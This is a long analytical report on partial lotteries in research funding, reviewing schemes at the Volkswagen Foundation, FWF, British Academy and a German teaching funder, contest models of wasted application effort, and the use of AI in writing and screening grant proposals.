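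Over the scheme's life, the foundation made 183 grants from more than 5,000 applications, though the yearly figures in Röbbecke and Simon's article add up to 184. It funded 67 of 2,303 applications (2.9%) in the four rounds before it introduced the draw, and 117 of 2,748 (4.3%) in the four rounds with the draw.

Röbbecke and Simon surveyed the 165 people who won grants up to 2019, and 123 replied. More than 80% said their project opened up new methods, and about two-thirds said it challenged accepted knowledge in their field. The grantees were describing their own projects, which they had entered in a competition for daring ideas, so their answers are weak evidence of how risky the work was.

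### Did the jury's favourites do better?

Ulrike Bischler, who managed the scheme, told Knoke that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications and that the groups did not differ in patent applications. She reported that the two groups also had similar success in later funding and careers in a 2025 talk to a network of funders run by DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* summarizes the talk.

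Both groups had passed the staff's triage and the jury's quality check, so comparing them can't show whether reviewing proposals is worthwhile. It tests only the last step, in which the jury picked its favourites from proposals it already considered fundable. If the jury could recognise the most promising projects at that point, its choices should have done better than a random pick from the same pool, but they didn't on the measures the foundation used. This is not surprising, since reviewers have trouble ranking proposals that are all good.

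The design may hide part of any advantage the jury had, however, because its favourites were also in the drum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drum held 60 proposals and 18 of them were the jury's favourites. Suppose also that 80% of the favourites would lead to a publication, but only 50% of the other 42. A random pick from the drum would then have this chance of leading to a publication:

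(18/60 × 80%) + (42/60 × 50%) = 59%

The favourites are really 30 percentage points better than the rest, but the comparison would show a gap of only 21. The gap shrinks further as the favourites' share of the drum grows. If the foundation excluded proposals chosen both ways from the lottery group when it compared results, the full 30-point gap would appear.

The groups were also small, with about half of the 99 grants from 2017 to 2019, or roughly 50 projects, in each. Given a publication rate of 60% in both, the margin of error for the difference is about plus or minus 19 percentage points. The comparison could therefore have missed a considerably higher publication rate among either the jury's choices or the projects drawn by lot.

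Whether a project published anything is a crude measure for a scheme that hoped for rare, large successes. If one in ten of the jury's favourites led to a breakthrough, compared with one in 25 of the drawn projects, two groups of 50 would contain five and two breakthroughs on average, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The share of projects with at least one paper could still be the same in both groups, say 60%. Bischler told Knoke that the results show the foundation "didn't get more diversity and fairness at the price of a reduction in quality". The data are consistent with that, but a moderate loss of quality would not have been detectable.

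### Did the draw bring in different people?

Before 2017, women submitted one in six of the successful proposals. With the draw, they submitted one in four, which matched their share of applicants. The proportions were the same among grantees who replied to Röbbecke and Simon's survey, where women were 8 of the 48 from the earlier rounds and 19 of the 75 from the later ones. With so few people, a difference this large would appear by chance at least a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed.

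The foundation also roughly doubled the number of grants per round in 2017. Simply funding twice as many of the jury's choices might also have shifted the mix of winners, because the jury would have had to look beyond its first favourites. The applicants may have changed too. Knoke writes that women's participation rose in the last rounds, whereas DORA's summary describes the make-up of the applicant pool as largely constant. Comparing the jury's choices with the drawn projects from the same years would avoid these problems, but the published figures on women compare the two periods instead.

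It is also unclear why a draw would help women in particular, since even before 2017 the jury did not know who had written the proposals. The foundation says the draw favours early-career researchers, a group that includes more women. Röbbecke and Simon's data only partly support this. The share of grantees under 40 rose from 29% to 49%, but the share who were postdocs or junior professors rose only from about 42% to 47%, and the share of full professors hardly changed.

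Even the change in age may partly reflect when the winners were surveyed. The evaluators surveyed the 2013–2016 winners in 2018, up to five years after their awards, but contacted later winners about a year after their funding began. If the questionnaire asked for current age, the earlier winners would look older for that reason alone.

A draw could more plausibly help unusual subjects. Anonymous review hides the applicant but not the topic, and a jury of eight to ten people can't cover every field. Bischler reported that small fields' share of grants was closer to their share of applications with the draw, while large fields had already received a proportionate share under anonymous review. DORA's summary gives no numbers for this, but this result bears most directly on the scheme's purpose, because a jury may undervalue a proposal from a field that none of its members know well.

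The foundation made its last "Experiment!" awards in 2021. Neither Knoke's article nor DORA's summary gives a reason for ending the scheme. Bischler was still presenting the lottery to other funders as a success in 2025, so there is no sign that the foundation ended it because the draw had worked badly.

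## Does a lottery help unusual proposals if reviewers screen them out first?

A lottery cannot help a proposal that never reaches the draw. In both New Zealand's Explorer Grants and the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!", most rejected proposals had failed before the draw. An applicant to such a scheme has to get past two stages, so the chance of winning is:

chance of an award = chance of passing the screen × chance of being drawn

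If reviewers reject every proposal of a certain kind, none of them can be funded, even if the funder can pay for everything in the draw. A noisy screen does less harm, because some unusual proposals get through by luck. The harm is greatest when reviewers share a dislike of risk, which is the problem exploratory lotteries are supposed to solve. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a private funder that has also picked grants by lot, argues that the top-scoring proposals are the ones with the least criticism, and that innovative ideas are more likely to attract criticism. The same argument applies equally to the scores that decide which proposals enter a draw.

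### Strict and lenient thresholds

A proposal scored 5, 5 and 1 averages 3.67, so it has no chance in a lottery that requires an average of 4, but the same chance as every other entrant in one that requires 3.5. A lower threshold also admits more competitors, so it helps a proposal with divided reviews less than it might seem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 proposals compete for ten grants and two reviewers score each one. Forty of the proposals divide opinion: half of all possible reviewers would give them 5, and the other half would give them 2. Ten are solid, and everyone gives them 4. The other fifty are mediocre, and everyone gives them 3. On average, the funder's choice of threshold then has these effects:

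| Average score needed | Proposals in the draw | Chance of being drawn | Divisive proposal's chance of passing | Divisive proposal's chance of a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3.5 | 40 | 25% | 75% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 90 | 11% | 75% | 8.3% |

At a threshold of 4, a divisive proposal needs two enthusiastic reviewers to enter the draw. At 3.5 it needs only one, so its chance of passing triples while the number of proposals in the draw doubles. Lowering the threshold to 3 adds the fifty mediocre proposals but no more divisive ones, which leaves divisive proposals worse off than at 4. A lower threshold helps a given kind of proposal only if its chance of passing rises by a larger factor than the number of proposals in the draw.

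A proposal that every reviewer scores 2 has no chance under any of these thresholds.

### How 1000 Ideas screens its proposals

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF), Austria's main public funder of basic research, runs a lottery scheme called 1000 Ideas that makes some allowance for proposals that split reviewers. It offers grants of €50,000 to €175,000 over 6 to 24 months for ideas that may be too early-stage for the FWF's other schemes (FWF, *1000 Ideas*, programme web page). The FWF's *Application Guidelines for the program 1000 Ideas* (2024) set out the official procedure. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which the FWF commissioned from the consultancy Technopolis, describes how the scheme works in practice.

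The project description must not reveal the applicant's name, career level or institution. FWF staff first check that each application follows the rules. The FWF sent 158 of 186 applications to review in 2022 and 212 of 250 in 2024, so about 15% dropped out in both years before any scientist had judged the idea.

Two members of the FWF's Scientific Board, who work in Austrian research, then score each remaining proposal from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. They judge its potential to transform a field and the suitability of its approach, including how well it deals with the risk of failure. The scores determine which of three groups it enters:

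- **Group A** has a mean score of at least 4. In whole numbers, that means 5-5, 5-4, 4-4 or 5-3. The FWF sometimes lowers the cut-off to as little as 3.75 if the Board has marked harshly.
- **Group B** has a mean below 4 and two scores that are more than two points apart. In whole numbers, only 5-2, 5-1 and 4-1 qualify.
- **Group C** contains everything else, including a proposal scored 4-2, whose scores are exactly two points apart.

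In one recent call with about 220 applications, 50 to 60 went into Group A, around 10 into Group B and the remaining 150 or so into Group C.

The proposals then go to an international jury of about 20 researchers from many disciplines. Two jury members must assess each Group A proposal in writing. At most one jury member reads each Group B or C proposal, and only if someone volunteers. Putting a proposal in Group B therefore flags a disagreement to the jury but doesn't guarantee another reading.

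The jury ranks the proposals it has read and meets to discuss the best ones and any others that members want to add. It then decides which are "worthy of funding" and chooses some of those for outright awards. Each jury member also has a wild card, a form of golden ticket, but can use it only on a proposal already judged worthy. The FWF then draws about as many winners from the remaining worthy proposals as the jury chose outright, currently using sealed letters. Winners never learn how they were chosen.

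Proposals that reach the pool but lose the draw can be resubmitted in the next call, but all other rejected proposals must skip it. If a split proposal is rejected because of which two Board members it happened to be assigned to, it can't be reviewed by different members the following year.

### How much does the draw decide?

The draw seems to turn away very few proposals. Decision statistics from the FWF (2025) divide that year's 225 rejections into groups of 198, 2 and 25, and those from the FWF (2022) give groups of 134, 4 and 28. The group of 28 matches the number of applications that never went to review in 2022. The FWF uses only two standard reasons for rejecting the others, so the smallest group in each year is probably the proposals that were worthy of funding but lost the draw.

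If so, 24 of the 222 proposals reviewed in 2025 reached the worthy pool, or 11%. Assuming the jury chose half of the 22 winners outright, the other 11 were drawn from the remaining 13 proposals, each of which had an 85% chance of being funded. The same calculation for 2022 gives a 71% chance. If the FWF had funded the entire pool, it would have made two more grants in 2025 and four more in 2022.

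The evaluation's survey also suggests that most proposals entering a draw were funded. Its totals imply that, of the 39 respondents whose proposals entered a draw, 33 won and 6 lost. Winners were about twice as likely to answer the survey, and after adjusting for this, the chance of being drawn was a little over 70%. However, 42 people answered a question meant for applicants who had lost the draw and resubmitted, which doesn't fit with a total of 6 losers. Many of them may not have known at which stage they had failed.

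1000 Ideas funded 107 of 1,135 applications (9.4%) over its first five calls. Vingre and colleagues also give a success rate of 7.5%, which doesn't match those totals. The lower rate may include applications that failed the staff check, which are not counted in the 1,135 for at least the three most recent calls.

### Did the riskier ideas get through?

Vingre and colleagues asked applicants whether their project was a risky idea with a significant chance of failure. Among those funded outright, 57% strongly agreed, compared with 46% of those who entered the draw and 40% of those rejected before it. The researchers take this as a sign that the procedure picks out risky ideas, as intended.

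The pattern is encouraging but weak. Only 30 people in the survey had received outright awards, and a gap as large as the one between them and the rejected applicants would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The gap also disappears if "somewhat agree" counts as agreement, since about 80% of winners and 82% of unfunded applicants then agree. Some winners had already started their projects and may have been describing difficulties they met later.

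But winners were less likely than unfunded applicants to agree strongly that their project challenged core assumptions in their field (31% against 38%) or offered new interdisciplinary perspectives (40% against 49%). These gaps could also be due to chance, but challenging a field's assumptions is closer to what the programme asks for than risk alone.

The survey totals imply that 45% of the winners picked by lot strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 57% of those the jury chose. If these figures are taken at face value, the jury rather than the draw deserves credit for funding risky ideas. A jury told to look for bold ideas may not need a lottery to stop it from favoring safe ones.

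### Does the draw favour novelty?

The evaluation nevertheless credits the lottery with bringing in more novel work. In *Funding high-risk research*, an article about the results, Vingre writes that with partial randomization, success depends less on past citations and more on signs of novelty and interdisciplinarity.

A fair draw gives every proposal in it the same chance. With 11 grants and 13 proposals, that chance is 11/13, whether the applicant has a conventional record or an unusual one. A draw can make the winners more novel than the jury's choices would have been, but only by reproducing the mix of proposals in the pool. If 30% of the pool is unusual and a cautious jury would have picked 10% unusual projects, a draw will raise the share to 30% on average, but no further.

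Vingre and colleagues base their claim on a regression that relates funding success to applicants' earlier papers, with separate estimates for applications marked "Selected in Lottery" and for all others. In the lottery group, citing a broader mix of fields by one standard deviation was associated with a 10.5 percentage point higher chance of funding. An increase of one standard deviation in past citations was associated with a 15.8 point lower chance. If this group contained everyone who entered a fair draw, both figures should be close to zero.

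Chance could explain some of this. Six survey respondents had lost a draw, and adjusting for the low response rate suggests that only about 20 proposals did so across the five calls, so a few people's records could skew the estimates. Vingre and colleagues call the results indicative because the numbers are small.

How they coded the data may also matter. They don't define "Selected in Lottery" in their annex. The group must include some unsuccessful applications, because there would be nothing to estimate if all of them had succeeded, but they don't specify which ones.

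The annex describes a data-cleaning rule that could create a false link with novelty. For anyone who won a 1000 Ideas grant, Vingre and colleagues kept only the first successful application and dropped the rest. A person who lost the draw, resubmitted and won is therefore not counted among the losers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 proposals enter fair draws. Half come from interdisciplinary applicants, whose papers span many fields, and half from applicants with narrower records. In each half, 25 win and 10 lose. Five of the interdisciplinary losers and one of the narrow losers later win outright, so the rule deletes their earlier losses. That leaves 25 wins out of 30 for the interdisciplinary group (83%) and 25 out of 34 for the narrow group (74%). The draws were fair, but they now appear to favour interdisciplinary applicants by almost ten percentage points.

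The comparison group is also a problem. Vingre and colleagues say they compare fundable proposals with and without a lottery, but their regressions cover between 686 and 792 applications. The worthy pools from all five calls probably held only about 130 proposals in total, so most of the comparison group must be proposals that the Board or the jury rejected. The regressions therefore compare a lottery among finalists with a screen applied to almost all applications.

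The study offers some evidence about that screen. Outside the lottery group, applicants were 2 percentage points less likely to win for each standard deviation increase in the breadth of fields their papers drew on. The estimate was the same, though less certain, for applicants whose papers differed more in wording from earlier work. Two points is a substantial difference when the overall award rate is 9.4%. The evidence is indirect because it concerns applicants' past papers, while reviewers saw only an anonymous proposal. Still, it supports the objection about screening better than it supports the claim that a lottery helps unusual proposals.

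### What the grants produced

Some of the funded projects were unusual. One team tested whether a receptor involved in immune responses plays a part in cerebral malaria, and found that switching off its gene in mice raised survival from 0% to 100%. A mathematician used tools from signal processing to study an old question about the best arrangement of points in a plane. Another group built an implantable electronic pump to deliver chemotherapy that can't otherwise reach the brain.

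Vingre and colleagues also looked for wider effects by comparing how applicants' publications changed after the funding decision. Winners' papers came to cite a broader mix of fields than those of unsuccessful applicants, by 0.027 on an index that runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.54. They found no clear effect on citations, how far papers displaced the work they built on, or how new their wording was. The evaluation's statement that the funding made research more novel therefore rests on a modest change in one of the six outcomes tested. Unsuccessful applicants are also an imperfect comparison, because most had failed the screen.

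The evaluation gives more weight to the spread of citations. A funder that takes risks should fund more flops and more hits. After adjusting for differences between researchers and for trends over time, citations did vary more among 1000 Ideas winners (standard deviation 3.01) than among winners of the FWF's ordinary project grants (2.45). Vingre and colleagues attribute the difference to the programme's funding conditions.

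But most of that gap also appears among unfunded applicants. Their standard deviations were 2.97 for 1000 Ideas and 2.52 for ordinary grants, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. Within 1000 Ideas, winners and losers had almost identical standard deviations, at 3.01 and 2.97. The programme seems to attract researchers whose citations vary a lot, and there is little sign that winning made them vary more.

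Failure is a more direct measure of risk. Of the 56 winners who answered the question, 12 (21%) had seen a main approach or hypothesis fail. But 25 projects were still under way, and the share among the other 31 was 39%, which is plausible for a scheme that asks applicants to have the "courage to fail". One researcher said the project was successful for learning but not for publishing, because the method wasn't advanced enough to answer the question.

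Only 14% of winners said they had secured follow-on funding, though another 81% were applying or planned to. The 12 winners who gave amounts in the survey reported €6.2 million in total, but ResearchFish, a system for recording the results of grants, lists €47.5 million, nearly three times the €16.3 million the FWF had spent on the programme. The ResearchFish total seems to come from only 22 entries, an average of more than €2 million each, and Vingre and colleagues acknowledge that it may include large collaborative grants only partly connected with the original project.

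Neither total measures what the programme added, because unfunded applicants might have raised money as well. Of the 56 unfunded 1000 Ideas applicants who had sought other support for the same or a similar idea, 30 had found it. However, 56% of winners believed that their project would not have happened without the grant. When asked what they had done or would do after the rejection, 14% of unfunded applicants chose applying elsewhere with a less risky version of their idea.

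### Ways past the screen

The simplest remedy is to admit more proposals to the draw. The FWF has room to do this, because few proposals currently lose the draw. If the jury had let 13 more proposals into the 2025 draw, the chance for those already in it would have dropped from 85% to 42%, and the added proposals would have had the same chance instead of none. The effect on the quality of funded research depends on how good those 13 were. A Board member told the evaluators that the FWF funds projects "despite" their risk, because the potential benefit is large, so the jury still has to reject ideas that are merely implausible. A more lenient jury also can't help proposals in Group C that none of its members have read.

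A rule that rescues proposals on which reviewers disagree is more precise. If half of all reviewers would give a proposal 5 and the other half 2, it has a 25% chance of landing in Group A, 50% in Group B and 25% in Group C. Group B should therefore catch many of the proposals that a plain average would lose. Guaranteeing each Group B proposal two jury readings would add little work. Ten such proposals would need 20 readings, on top of the 100 to 120 that Group A already requires. Some of these proposals will have a flaw that only the low scorer noticed, but a second pair of readers has a chance to find it.

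A rule based on disagreement does not help a proposal that both reviewers dislike. If Board members share a prejudice against an idea, they will agree on a low score and send the proposal to Group C.

Anonymity removes one reason for that kind of agreement. Reviewers can't mark down a proposal because its author is unknown or new to the field, and the postdocs interviewed for the evaluation thought this had helped them. But anonymity doesn't protect an idea that looks strange. The programme also remains closed to complete outsiders, because applicants need a doctorate and at least two suitable publications. Anonymity can also fail in a country as small as Austria. One reviewer in a small field tried to work out who had written two proposals and got one right. Jury members have agreed not to look applicants up online, and most work outside Austria, but the Board members who do the first screening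 know the local researchers best.

For that reason, Vingre and colleagues recommend giving the first screening to trained staff or to reviewers from abroad. In response, the FWF said it was considering a larger pool of international reviewers, mainly to relieve the Board and cover more fields. It has made any changes dependent on its budget for 2027 to 2029. Foreign reviewers would be less likely to recognise an applicant, but they may be just as wary of risk as Austrian ones. The evaluation's suggested replacement also produces a ranked shortlist from the reviewers' scores and has no equivalent of Group B, so it could treat proposals that divide reviewers worse than the current system does.

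Choosing reviewers who work further from a proposal's topic might do more to help unusual ideas. Reviewers told the evaluators that they often found ideas outside their own field more exciting, and that they were more critical of proposals close to their own work because they could see the limits. Generalists might therefore let more unusual ideas through, including some that a specialist would know can't work. Grand Challenges, which funds early-stage ideas in global health, uses both kinds of reviewer. Specialists assess the proposals while a panel of proven innovators reads them separately, and any one member of that panel can mark a proposal for funding. The proposal doesn't have to win over a jury first, as it does for the FWF's wild cards.

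A funder can also hold the lottery first, drawing lots among short expressions of interest and inviting only those drawn to write a full proposal for review. Suppose that 200 applicants want 20 grants, and a panel that read everything would rank a certain unusual proposal 50th. It would have no chance in an ordinary competition. If the funder first draws 40 applicants at random, the proposal has a 20% chance of being among them. It would then probably rank about tenth of the 40, high enough to be funded. The panel is just as conservative as before, but it has to fund half of what it reads instead of a tenth. The drawback is that the proposal the panel would have ranked first sees its chance of funding drop from near certainty to 20%.

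## Do lotteries reduce the work of applying, or attract more applications?

If a funder holds the lottery before asking for full proposals, most applicants never have to write one. Even a draw held after review gives applicants less reason to polish their proposals. But people who would not enter an ordinary competition may enter a lottery because they think they have a fair chance. If enough of them do, applicants as a group could spend more time applying than before.

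### Why competing for a few grants wastes research time

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant competition as a contest that researchers enter by giving up time for research. The funder can't observe how good an idea is, so it ranks the proposals. Each researcher chooses how strong a proposal to write by weighing the chance of winning against the time lost:

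payoff = (v + v₀) × η(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x)

Here v is the scientific value of the project, and v₀ is any private benefit of winning, such as promotion. The chance that a proposal of strength x wins is η(x) (eta), and c(v, x) is the value of the research that the applicant gives up to write it. Writing the proposal also sharpens the applicant's ideas, so the applicant recovers a share k of that value. A strong proposal takes less work if the idea behind it is good, which is why proposals help the funder find good ideas.

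Suppose that 100 researchers compete for 15 grants and that reviewers judge proposals perfectly. The 15 best projects win. Competition raises the standard until the researcher with the weakest winning project, worth v\*, only breaks even. Under Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative assumptions about costs, a winner with a project worth v loses this much research to writing:

loss = (v\* + v₀) × v\* / v

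The researchers' projects range in value from 0.25 to 1, and low values are the most common. The top 15% are worth at least 0.71. If there are no private benefits, a researcher with a project worth 0.8 gives up research worth 0.71 × 0.71 / 0.8 = 0.63 to win.

Now suppose that the funder draws the 15 winners from the best 45 proposals. The weakest project in the draw is worth about 0.5, which lowers the standard. Each entrant also has only a one-in-three chance, which justifies only a third of the effort that a certain grant would. The same researcher now gives up ⅓ × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.10. For the whole group, the formulas give these totals:

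| Procedure | Value of the 15 funded projects | Research lost to writing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 15 | 12.10 | 9.43 | 2.67 |
| Draw 15 from the top 45 | 9.97 | 5.74 | 4.23 |

The draw funds weaker projects on average, but the research time it saves is worth more than the project value it loses. The ranked competition does even worse if winning also brings each researcher a private benefit of 0.25. Applicants then give up research worth 12.8 to win projects worth 12.1, a net loss to science of 0.7, while the draw still produces a gain of 1.3.

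Gross and Bergstrom did not base their values on data, so these numbers are not estimates. Their general result is that the effort needed to win a grant approaches the value of the research as grants become scarce. Noisy review reduces this effort, because researchers gain little from further polishing if reviewers can't tell the best proposals apart.

In the example, the best option is a draw among all 100 researchers with no proposals, which gives a gain of 7.5. But this result assumes that the list of applicants is fixed and that even the worst project is worth 0.25. A real funder that asked for nothing would soon attract many worthless projects.

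*Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) questions whether time spent raising funds is wasted. In a survey, 2,640 professors at major US universities expected to spend about seven hours a week, or 15% of their working time, raising funds. Those who expected to spend more time on it did not expect to do significantly less research, after allowing for their expected funding and other differences. This evidence is weak because the answers were forecasts and only 3.3% of the professors invited completed the survey.

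Myers's theoretical point is stronger. The share k doesn't appear in the formula for the loss, because applicants who get more out of writing write more. But proposals may also produce knowledge that benefits other people. Applicants ignore that benefit when they decide how hard to work, so the loss to society could be smaller than the model implies.

### When more people enter

*Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) shows how a draw can attract people who would otherwise not apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 equally able researchers compete for 25 grants, each worth 100 hours of work to the winner. If review is perfectly accurate and the best proposals win, 25 researchers enter and spend 100 hours each. The other 75 stay out because they could win only by spending more than the grant is worth. If the funder instead draws lots among proposals above a suitable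 threshold, all 100 enter and spend 25 hours each, so the total is still 2,500 hours.

In that case the draw spreads the work over more people without reducing it. Valvassori Bolgè finds, however, that when review is very noisy, a ranked competition produces more total effort than a lottery. Since panels have trouble ranking good proposals, a draw may well reduce effort in practice, but we can't tell from theory by how much.

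The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its Small Research Grants since 2022. Its Fellows decide which applications are good enough to enter the draw. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round. It also gives a rise of about 70%, which may be an average over several rounds. About 60% qualified for the draw each time, so roughly 660 entered the latest one, more than the total number that used to apply.

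If the number of awards stays the same, the rise from 600 to 1,100 applications cuts an applicant's chance by 45%. With 120 awards, it would fall from 20% to 11%. Applicants as a group save time only if the average application takes less than 55% of the time it took before. The academy wanted applicants to spend less time on the process, but its announcement gives no figures for the hours they spend. New Zealand applicants reported that a draw did not change how long they spent preparing.

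### Who were the extra applicants?

Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications before the draw was introduced and 19% afterwards. If those shares apply to rounds of 600 and 1,100, their applications rose from about 80 to about 210, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the total increase. Their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. That share was already close to their share of applications, so most of the gain came from more of them applying. For Black or Black British researchers, the share of applications rose from 3% to 4% and the share of awards from 2% to 3%.

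The geographical change was smaller. Researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, together with independent researchers, won 87% of awards, compared with 85% before.

Other things could have raised applications too. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the year the trial began, and made applications easier to write. Applicants who pass the threshold but lose the draw also have good reason to try again, so some of the extra applications may come from the same people. Applications have also risen at funders that don't use lotteries. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across the European Union, reports that applications for its Advanced Grants rose by 37% in two years (ERC, 2026).

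Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, tried to separate the effect of the draw from such trends. They compared the change in applicant numbers for the small grants with that for two of the academy's fellowships that had no draw, and they attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery. Numbers rose at both the UK's large research universities and its other universities, and rose disproportionately among Asian and British Asian applicants.

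This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because it removes trends that affected all three schemes equally. But people apply for small grants and fellowships for different reasons. If AI tools make people more willing to apply for a few thousand pounds but don't affect fellowship applications, the difference would look like an effect of the lottery.

### Drawing lots before anyone writes a proposal

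The Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, a German funder, has tried to save work by holding the draw before applicants write full proposals. Its Freiraum programme pays up to €400,000 over two years for new ideas in university teaching. In the first round, in 2022, the foundation accepted 600 proposals for review on a first-come, first-served basis. From 2023 it asked for an expression of interest of at most 1,500 characters and drew 500 at random from those that met the formal rules. The applicants drawn had seven weeks to write a full proposal of up to 9,000 characters, which two academics and a student reviewed.

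Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, report what happened:

| Round | Procedure | First-stage entries | Applicants with full proposals | Funded applicants | Women's share of applicants | Women's share of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First come, first served | None | 655 | 234 | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| 2023 | Lottery first | 4,918 | 481 | 174 | 44.7% | 46.6% |
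| 2024 | Lottery first | 6,033 | 461 | 152 | 45.1% | 47.4% |

They found that the lottery-first procedure cost 68% less than a conventional competition would have. To estimate its cost in 2024, they asked applicants and reviewers how many hours they had spent. An expression of interest took the applicant and any collaborators about 11 hours in total, and a full proposal took 72. At €40 an hour, the 6,033 expressions of interest and 500 full proposals cost about €4.0 million. Reviewing and administration brought the total to €4.19 million, or 8% of the money on offer.

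The conventional competition was hypothetical. Luebber and colleagues asked applicants how likely they would have been to submit a full proposal without a draw, then used the answers to simulate who would have submitted one. Across 1,000 simulations, the average cost was €13.13 million, or 26% of the budget, which implies more than 4,000 full proposals.

People may overestimate their willingness to do 72 hours of work, and only 81 applicants gave usable answers about full proposals. But the finding that the lottery cost less is fairly secure, because the conventional competition would have cost more even if only a quarter of the applicants had written full proposals.

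The lottery probably cost more, however, than the procedure it replaced. Assuming the same hours and wages, writing and reviewing 600 proposals would cost about €1.8 million. This excludes the time of anyone who wrote a proposal in 2022 and found that the foundation had stopped accepting them. The savings depend on comparing the lottery with an open competition that the foundation never held.

The figures on women come from real rounds, but the foundation did not assign applicants to the two procedures at random. The rounds took place in different years, and the foundation also raised the number of academics reviewing each proposal from one to two. A race to submit first may have been especially hard on people with little spare time, so the comparison is weak evidence of how women would fare in ordinary review. The increase in women's share of awards is also uncertain. Luebber and colleagues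 tested only for an increase, and neither year's result would meet the usual standard of significance in a test that allowed for a change in either direction.

### Good ideas that nobody reads

In 2024 the draw selected 500 of the 5,792 eligible ideas at random, so even the best idea had only an 8.6% chance of advancing. The foundation then funded the best third of those 500 instead of the best 2.6% of all eligible ideas.

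A rough calculation shows how much a draw before review could lower the quality of the winners. Suppose proposal quality follows a bell curve and a single review has a reliability of 0.2, near the low end of the Norwegian estimates. The 152 winners would be 1.34 standard deviations better than the average proposal if two reviewers read every eligible proposal, but only 0.63 better if two reviewers read just the 461 proposals left after the draw.

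Luebber and colleagues suggest using some of the time saved to add reviewers. With twelve reviewers for each drawn proposal, the figure would rise to 0.95, which recovers a little under half of the loss. This would take less than half the reading that the full competition would need.

Having reviewers read every application is less useful if they share a dislike of unusual ideas. In Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025), Krach accepts that a draw may miss great ideas, and Luebber makes a similar point by asking whether any other system is better at finding them.

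Reviewers in the German trial rated the drawn proposals slightly below the middle of a scale from "worse than expected" to "better than expected". So the drawn proposals were not unusually bad as a group, but the ratings don't measure how good the discarded ones were.

### AI-written applications

AI tools make proposals easier to write, but in Gross and Bergstrom's model, applicants save no effort if the tools help them all equally. Everyone writes a stronger proposal, and the standard rises until winners give up as much research as before. If AI also makes it as easy to write a strong proposal about a poor idea as about a good one, the loss grows. In the example with 15 grants and no lottery, the loss rises from 9.4 to 10.6, while the projects are worth 12.1.

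Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied proposals to NSF and NIH from two large US universities and all the awards the agencies made public. They estimated AI use from patterns in the wording of abstracts and found it rose sharply from 2023. When a researcher used more AI, the proposal tended to be closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Among funded projects, moving from low to high AI use was associated with a drop of four to five percentile points in distinctiveness.

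The ideas seem to be less distinctive, not just the wording, because having an AI model reword old abstracts barely changed their distinctiveness scores. Proposals with higher AI use were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded at NIH, but there was no clear difference at NSF. This correlation doesn't show that AI use improves the chance of funding, since researchers may use AI more on the kinds of project NIH already tends to fund. If it does, though, applicants have a reason to keep using AI even as proposals become more alike.

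In 2025 NIH barred applications substantially developed by AI and limited each lead scientist to six applications a year. It cited evidence that AI tools had allowed lead scientists to submit more than 40 applications in a single round (NIH 2025).

### Caps, bans and shorter forms

The 2011 paper *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* uses the "Scientist's Dilemma" to argue for capping the number of proposals each researcher can submit. Each researcher gains by submitting more proposals, but when everyone does, they all do more work for the same money. If 100 researchers compete for 20 grants and submit two proposals each, every proposal has a 10% chance. With a limit of one each, the chance is 20%, so researchers can expect the same number of grants for half the writing.

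NIH's cap on applications stops extreme cases but is too loose to reduce the workload much. The agency expects it to affect relatively few scientists.

A cap on applications per person also can't stop the total from rising when more people apply. The ERC normally allows an applicant only one proposal under its 2027 programme. Yet its latest call for Starting Grants, which go to early-career researchers, attracted 7,710 applications, up 60% in a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) puts the number of grants at 373, which gives a success rate of 4.8%, down from the 8.8% reported in UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026). AI can't explain the whole increase, because the ERC had just extended eligibility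 from seven to ten years after the doctorate.

The ERC also bans some unsuccessful applicants from trying again. According to *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*, researchers can't enter the matching 2027 call if they got the lowest grade, C, at the first step in 2025 or 2026, or a B in 2026. The ban removes the proposals that reviewers liked least, where their judgement is most reliable. But it also gives researchers a reason to avoid unusual ideas, because a low grade from a harsh panel can bar them from the next competition too.

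Some funders ask universities to choose which proposals to submit. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, plans to work with institutions to limit demand for popular calls. Luebber and colleagues object that this moves the work to universities and adds any biases in their internal selection.

AI could also do the first screening. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI was used to reject half the applications to a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call before anyone read them. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that the organizer, CRANE, agreed to look at all the applications again after a backlash.

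*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) tested six fairly small open-weight models on 2,267 UK applications. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. The model was therefore only a little worse than a human reviewer at predicting another reviewer's score, but both predicted it poorly. UKRI is starting with a safer test that will compare AI assessments of past applications with its actual decisions. Even a good AI screen would save time only for reviewers, because applicants would already have written their proposals.

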